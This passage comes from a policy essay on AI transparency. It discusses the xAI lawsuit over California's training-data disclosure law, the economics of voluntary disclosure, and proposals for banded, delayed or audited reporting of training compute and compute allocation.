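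- **Property.** xAI had described the industry in general terms without alleging that its own datasets were unique, or much larger or smaller than its competitors'. Its complaint even acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".
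- **Speech.** This was xAI's strongest claim, and Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that it would succeed. He treated the disclosures as commercial speech, which states can regulate more easily than other speech. In his view, it strained belief that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from its training data. He left open whether California could have achieved its aim with less disclosure.
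- **Vagueness.** xAI objected that the law doesn't define "dataset", but used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty. Bernal thought it too early to settle some other questions about the law's scope.

The order leaves open whether dataset sizes can be trade secrets. As Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) notes, the court accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically qualify. With a fuller record, xAI could still try to show that its figures qualify.

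It would be hard to show that a broad range is a secret. AB 2013 lets developers give the number of data points in general ranges, and in July 2026 xAI ticked "More than 10 trillion tokens" in its EU filing for Grok 4.5. It can hardly claim that the same range for the same model is still secret in California. The dispute matters more for narrower ranges, which a future law might require.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and on 18 November asked it to reverse Bernal's order. As of 28 November the court had not published a decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The ruling could reach well beyond training data. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad win for xAI on free speech could undermine other transparency laws, including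 future ones. A forecaster who expects better data from new US disclosure laws should allow for that possibility.

### What overseers and rightsholders want

Groups that want more disclosure want different information. An illustrator trying to find out whether a company trained on her drawings needs dataset names and collection dates. It makes no difference to her whether the model was trained on 12 trillion tokens or 50 trillion. Reporting dataset size in finer bands would mainly help forecasters and officials.

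Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticises the EU form for accepting broad ranges instead of precise figures for dataset size, composition and origin. It also rejects the trade-secret defence, arguing that the major developers all pretrain on essentially the same material (all the public data they can get), so complete summaries would reveal no meaningful competitive secret. It suggests that the companies may be reluctant to admit how similar their data is.

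This contradicts xAI's claim that differences between datasets give each company its edge. The domain lists in the EU filings could help resolve the disagreement, since Open Future predicts that they will be nearly identical. If Open Future is right, publishing finer data figures would do developers little harm, but forecasters would also gain little, because they could already guess one company's total from another's. If xAI is right, the figures would help both forecasters and rivals. Each is probably partly right, because two companies with the same web pages can still filter them differently, repeat them a different number of times and add different amounts of synthetic text.

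Several groups have filed briefs in xAI's appeal. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that a few companies control what the public can know about AI systems, and that transparency laws can break this monopoly. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises another brief, which argues that if developers don't disclose their training data, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model saw a benchmark's questions in training. If it did, its scores overstate its ability, and any forecast built on them starts too high. To check for this, a forecaster would again need to know what was in the data, and a size band wouldn't help.

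Officials at the EU's AI Office can already obtain compute and parameter counts to two significant figures, so the case for publishing them rests on what outsiders can add. Outsiders can find mistakes, as Sturb and LawrenceC did when they discovered an error that had inflated a published estimate of GPT-5.5's size several-fold. They could do so only because the underlying data was public. Voters and legislators also can't sensibly debate the pace of AI if only the companies and a few officials can measure it.

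### What silence reveals

Some companies disclose figures that no law requires, and economists have studied why. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that buyers can often treat a seller's silence as bad news.

Suppose developers' models have efficiency scores spread evenly between 0 and 10. Each developer wants outsiders to think its score is high, and can publish proof of its score without any downside. If none publish, outsiders assume an average score of 5, so every developer above 5 gains by publishing. Outsiders then know that the silent developers are below 5 and assume 2.5, so those above 2.5 publish as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until the only silent developer is the worst one, which gains nothing by publishing.

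This unravelling has not happened in frontier AI, partly because published figures inform rivals and outsiders usually can't verify them. The argument also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as good news, but an enormous training run may please investors and alarm regulators. A forecaster therefore shouldn't conclude that a silent developer must have the largest or smallest model. Silence justifies at most a moderate shift in the forecast, as in the earlier example, where a refusal to answer raised the chance of exceeding 10^26 FLOP from 27% to 43%.

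There are a few signs of the same pressure, however. Each company that publishes a loss curve makes it slightly more awkward for the others to withhold theirs. When Anthropic published its curve after OpenAI's, Kaplan acknowledged that companies rarely share such data and wrote that he was "responding in kind".

#### When coarse figures reveal more

In *Coarse Grades* (2018), Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen explain why organisations that certify quality often publish only a pass even when they have measured an exact score. Applying for a certificate costs something, so a firm of middling quality may not apply if the public will see its unimpressive score, but it may well apply if it would receive the same pass as better firms. Because more firms apply, the public can learn more from pass grades than from exact scores.

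Suppose that publishing an efficiency score now hurts a developer as much as losing four points of reputation, because rivals learn from it. If developers can publish only exact scores, only those above 8 do so. A developer at exactly 8 would end up with 8 − 4 = 4 by publishing, the same as by staying silent, because outsiders credit silent developers, whose scores run from 0 to 8, with 4. If developers can instead publish only "above 5", all those above 5 do so. Outsiders credit them with 7.5, which leaves 3.5 after subtracting the four points, compared with 2.5 for staying silent. Outsiders' typical (root-mean-square) error falls from 2.1 points to 1.4.

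The example understates the advantage of coarse reporting because it assumes that publishing "above 5" harms a developer as much as publishing an exact score, when rivals would learn less from "above 5". Statements like Anthropic's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP are therefore welcome, since a company that had to choose between publishing an exact figure and publishing nothing might well have published nothing.

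But Harbaugh and Rasmusen's argument is about voluntary disclosure, so it gives little support to wide bands on a compulsory form. Developers can't lawfully opt out of the EU summary, and since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to publish one. Coarse bands may still have the more modest benefit of reducing delays and lawsuits, but developers would probably resist bands with one extra boundary at 30 trillion tokens no more than they resist the current ones.

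### Ways to disclose less than an exact figure

Delayed reporting is an underrated option. Suppose developers published each model's exact training compute one year after release. Forecasters would have to add a year's growth to estimate the compute of a current model. If the standard deviation of that growth is a factor of two, the 90% interval would extend by a factor of about 3 either way, making it about as wide as a range of one order of magnitude published at release. Forecasters could also check their old estimates against the exact figures, which they can almost never do for closed models. Rivals would learn how efficient a company had been a year earlier, but its methods would probably have changed since.

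Giving exact figures only to regulators protects the developer better, but forecasters get nothing unless regulators publish something based on those figures. The AI Office could announce each year how many models it knows of in each compute band. These counts would be enough to score forecasts like Kumar and Manning's without exposing most individual models. They wouldn't protect a company with the only model in the highest band, so the office might have to merge the top bands.

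A trusted third party can examine evidence that a company won't publish or send to a government. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best recent example. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers knew what kind of evidence was missing. But a forecaster still can't use a conclusion such as "moderate acceleration" in a calculation. Third parties would be much more useful to forecasters if companies let them publish wide numerical ranges, for example that compute per model grew between twofold and fivefold.

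For training compute, it would probably be best for developers to publish a band half an order of magnitude wide at release and the exact figure a year later, while giving regulators the exact figure at release. The band would be narrow enough for forecasters to distinguish large changes in compute from large changes in methods. Rivals would learn less from it than they can already guess from a company's prices, speed and benchmark scores, since they know what similar models cost to run.

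### Proposals for new reports

#### Compute for every model

In the Our World in Data article, Bachler and two co-authors argue that companies should have to publish how much computation they use to train their models. They stress that this would be easy, because companies already have the numbers and wouldn't need to build a reporting system. They compare the present with the Industrial Revolution, when people needed to know whether growth came from more workers and longer hours, which have obvious limits, or from better machines, to see how far it would go.

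Forecasters would gain more from this proposal than from any of the others, because it would replace estimates that can be wrong by a factor of 30. Rivals would learn how efficiently each company trains its models, but not how it achieves that efficiency. Reporting in bands half an order of magnitude wide would preserve most of the benefit, because the error would be about a factor of 1.7 in either direction.

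Separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning would be more useful than a total, because forecasters know so little about how much the growth of reinforcement learning adds to capabilities. Separate figures would also show rivals how a company divides its effort between the two stages, so there is a stronger case for delaying their release than for delaying the total.

#### Anthropic's compute allocation

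In September 2026 Anthropic proposed three public measures: how much AI research AI systems carry out themselves, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. It chose the third partly because, it says, compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). It also plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its internal risk assessment teams, so that they can monitor these measures.

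Anthropic's first snapshot covered 13 to 20 July. Safety work took about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development, and AI-driven research took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The snapshot covers only one week, so a large training run starting or ending could change the shares considerably.

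The company's securities filing covers a longer period. It shows that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). This partly answers the earlier worry that Anthropic's rapid revenue growth had made its 60% research share out of date. If the pattern continued into the third quarter, when spending was almost $10 billion by You's estimate, about $6 billion for research still looks reasonable.

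None of these shares gives the size of a training run. Knowing that two-thirds of a company's compute goes to research lowers the ceiling on any one run by only a third, when that ceiling may be 50 times too high. The report would be far more useful with one more line giving the largest training run's share of compute and its duration. Suppose Anthropic had disclosed that its largest run used 5% of its compute for 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 0.84 to 1.72 million H100s at the end of 2025. If each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run would have used between 1.3 × 10^26 and 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. A rival could do the same calculation, so this line would reveal almost as much as publishing the run's total compute.

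#### Audited allocation reports

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants outside auditors to verify such reports. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any agreement to slow AI development would need this verification, because a company could evade nearly every limit by doing forbidden work on unmonitored computers. Auditors would therefore have to check that the company is using its visible compute as reported and that it has no hidden compute. Lifland would like the results to be public but considers this less important than the audit.

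Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how to produce the report:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip and who started it.
2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit and sorts the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't, using both AI and human reviewers. It also estimates how much compute is idle.
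3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as not advancing capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

Sorting the jobs is the hardest part, because much safety research also makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen would count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities work. They don't think the basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat, but they estimate that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. That is much smaller than the errors in most outside estimates of compute.

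In one of their made-up examples, a company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research. In another, it has agreed to slow down and uses only 20% for that research, with 51% going to customers. If the company's total compute grew fourfold as it made that change, its compute for capabilities research would grow by only about 20%. A forecaster who watched chip purchases alone would expect that compute to grow fourfold too, and the resulting estimate would be more than three times too high.

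These reports would be most useful in a slowdown, when chip counts stop being a guide to research. In ordinary times, they would show growth in the compute available for experiments, one of the inputs to better methods. Rivals would learn roughly how aggressively a company was investing in research. If reports came every two weeks, rivals might also notice when the company moved chips from serving customers to a big training run, and could guess when its next model was due. Quarterly totals would hide most of that from rivals, and forecasters would lose little information. An auditor or regulator checking compliance could still see the two-week figures.

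#### Capabilities instead of inputs

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the policy analyst Dean Ball would let companies keep their inputs secret. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they proposed that a company should tell the public when it first sees that a model has reached a major new capability, as defined in the company's own safety plan. The company wouldn't have to explain how the model reached it. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.

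Kokotajlo and Ball disagreed about SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed, but agreed that the public couldn't debate AI policy without knowing what companies were building. They were particularly worried that a company could develop a world-changing system in secret.

Such notices would help forecasters most by covering models that companies haven't released, so the public record would lag less. Forecasters also wouldn't have to estimate compute from parameters and then capabilities from compute, which is an uncertain process. But each company defines its own capability levels, so notices from different companies might not be comparable, and a notice reveals only that a model has passed a level, not by how much. If the company is anonymous, forecasters can update their estimate of the frontier but not of any one developer's progress.

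Rivals would learn that the capability is achievable, but nothing about data, model size or cost. A company deciding whether to spend a billion dollars on an uncertain approach would be more willing to do so if it knew that someone had already succeeded, even if it didn't know who.

The proposed notices would not show whether the capability came from more compute or better methods, so a forecaster would know sooner where the frontier is but not how fast it could keep moving. Adding a compute band to each notice would help forecasters estimate that pace, but it would also make an anonymous company easier to identify, since few companies can afford the largest training runs.
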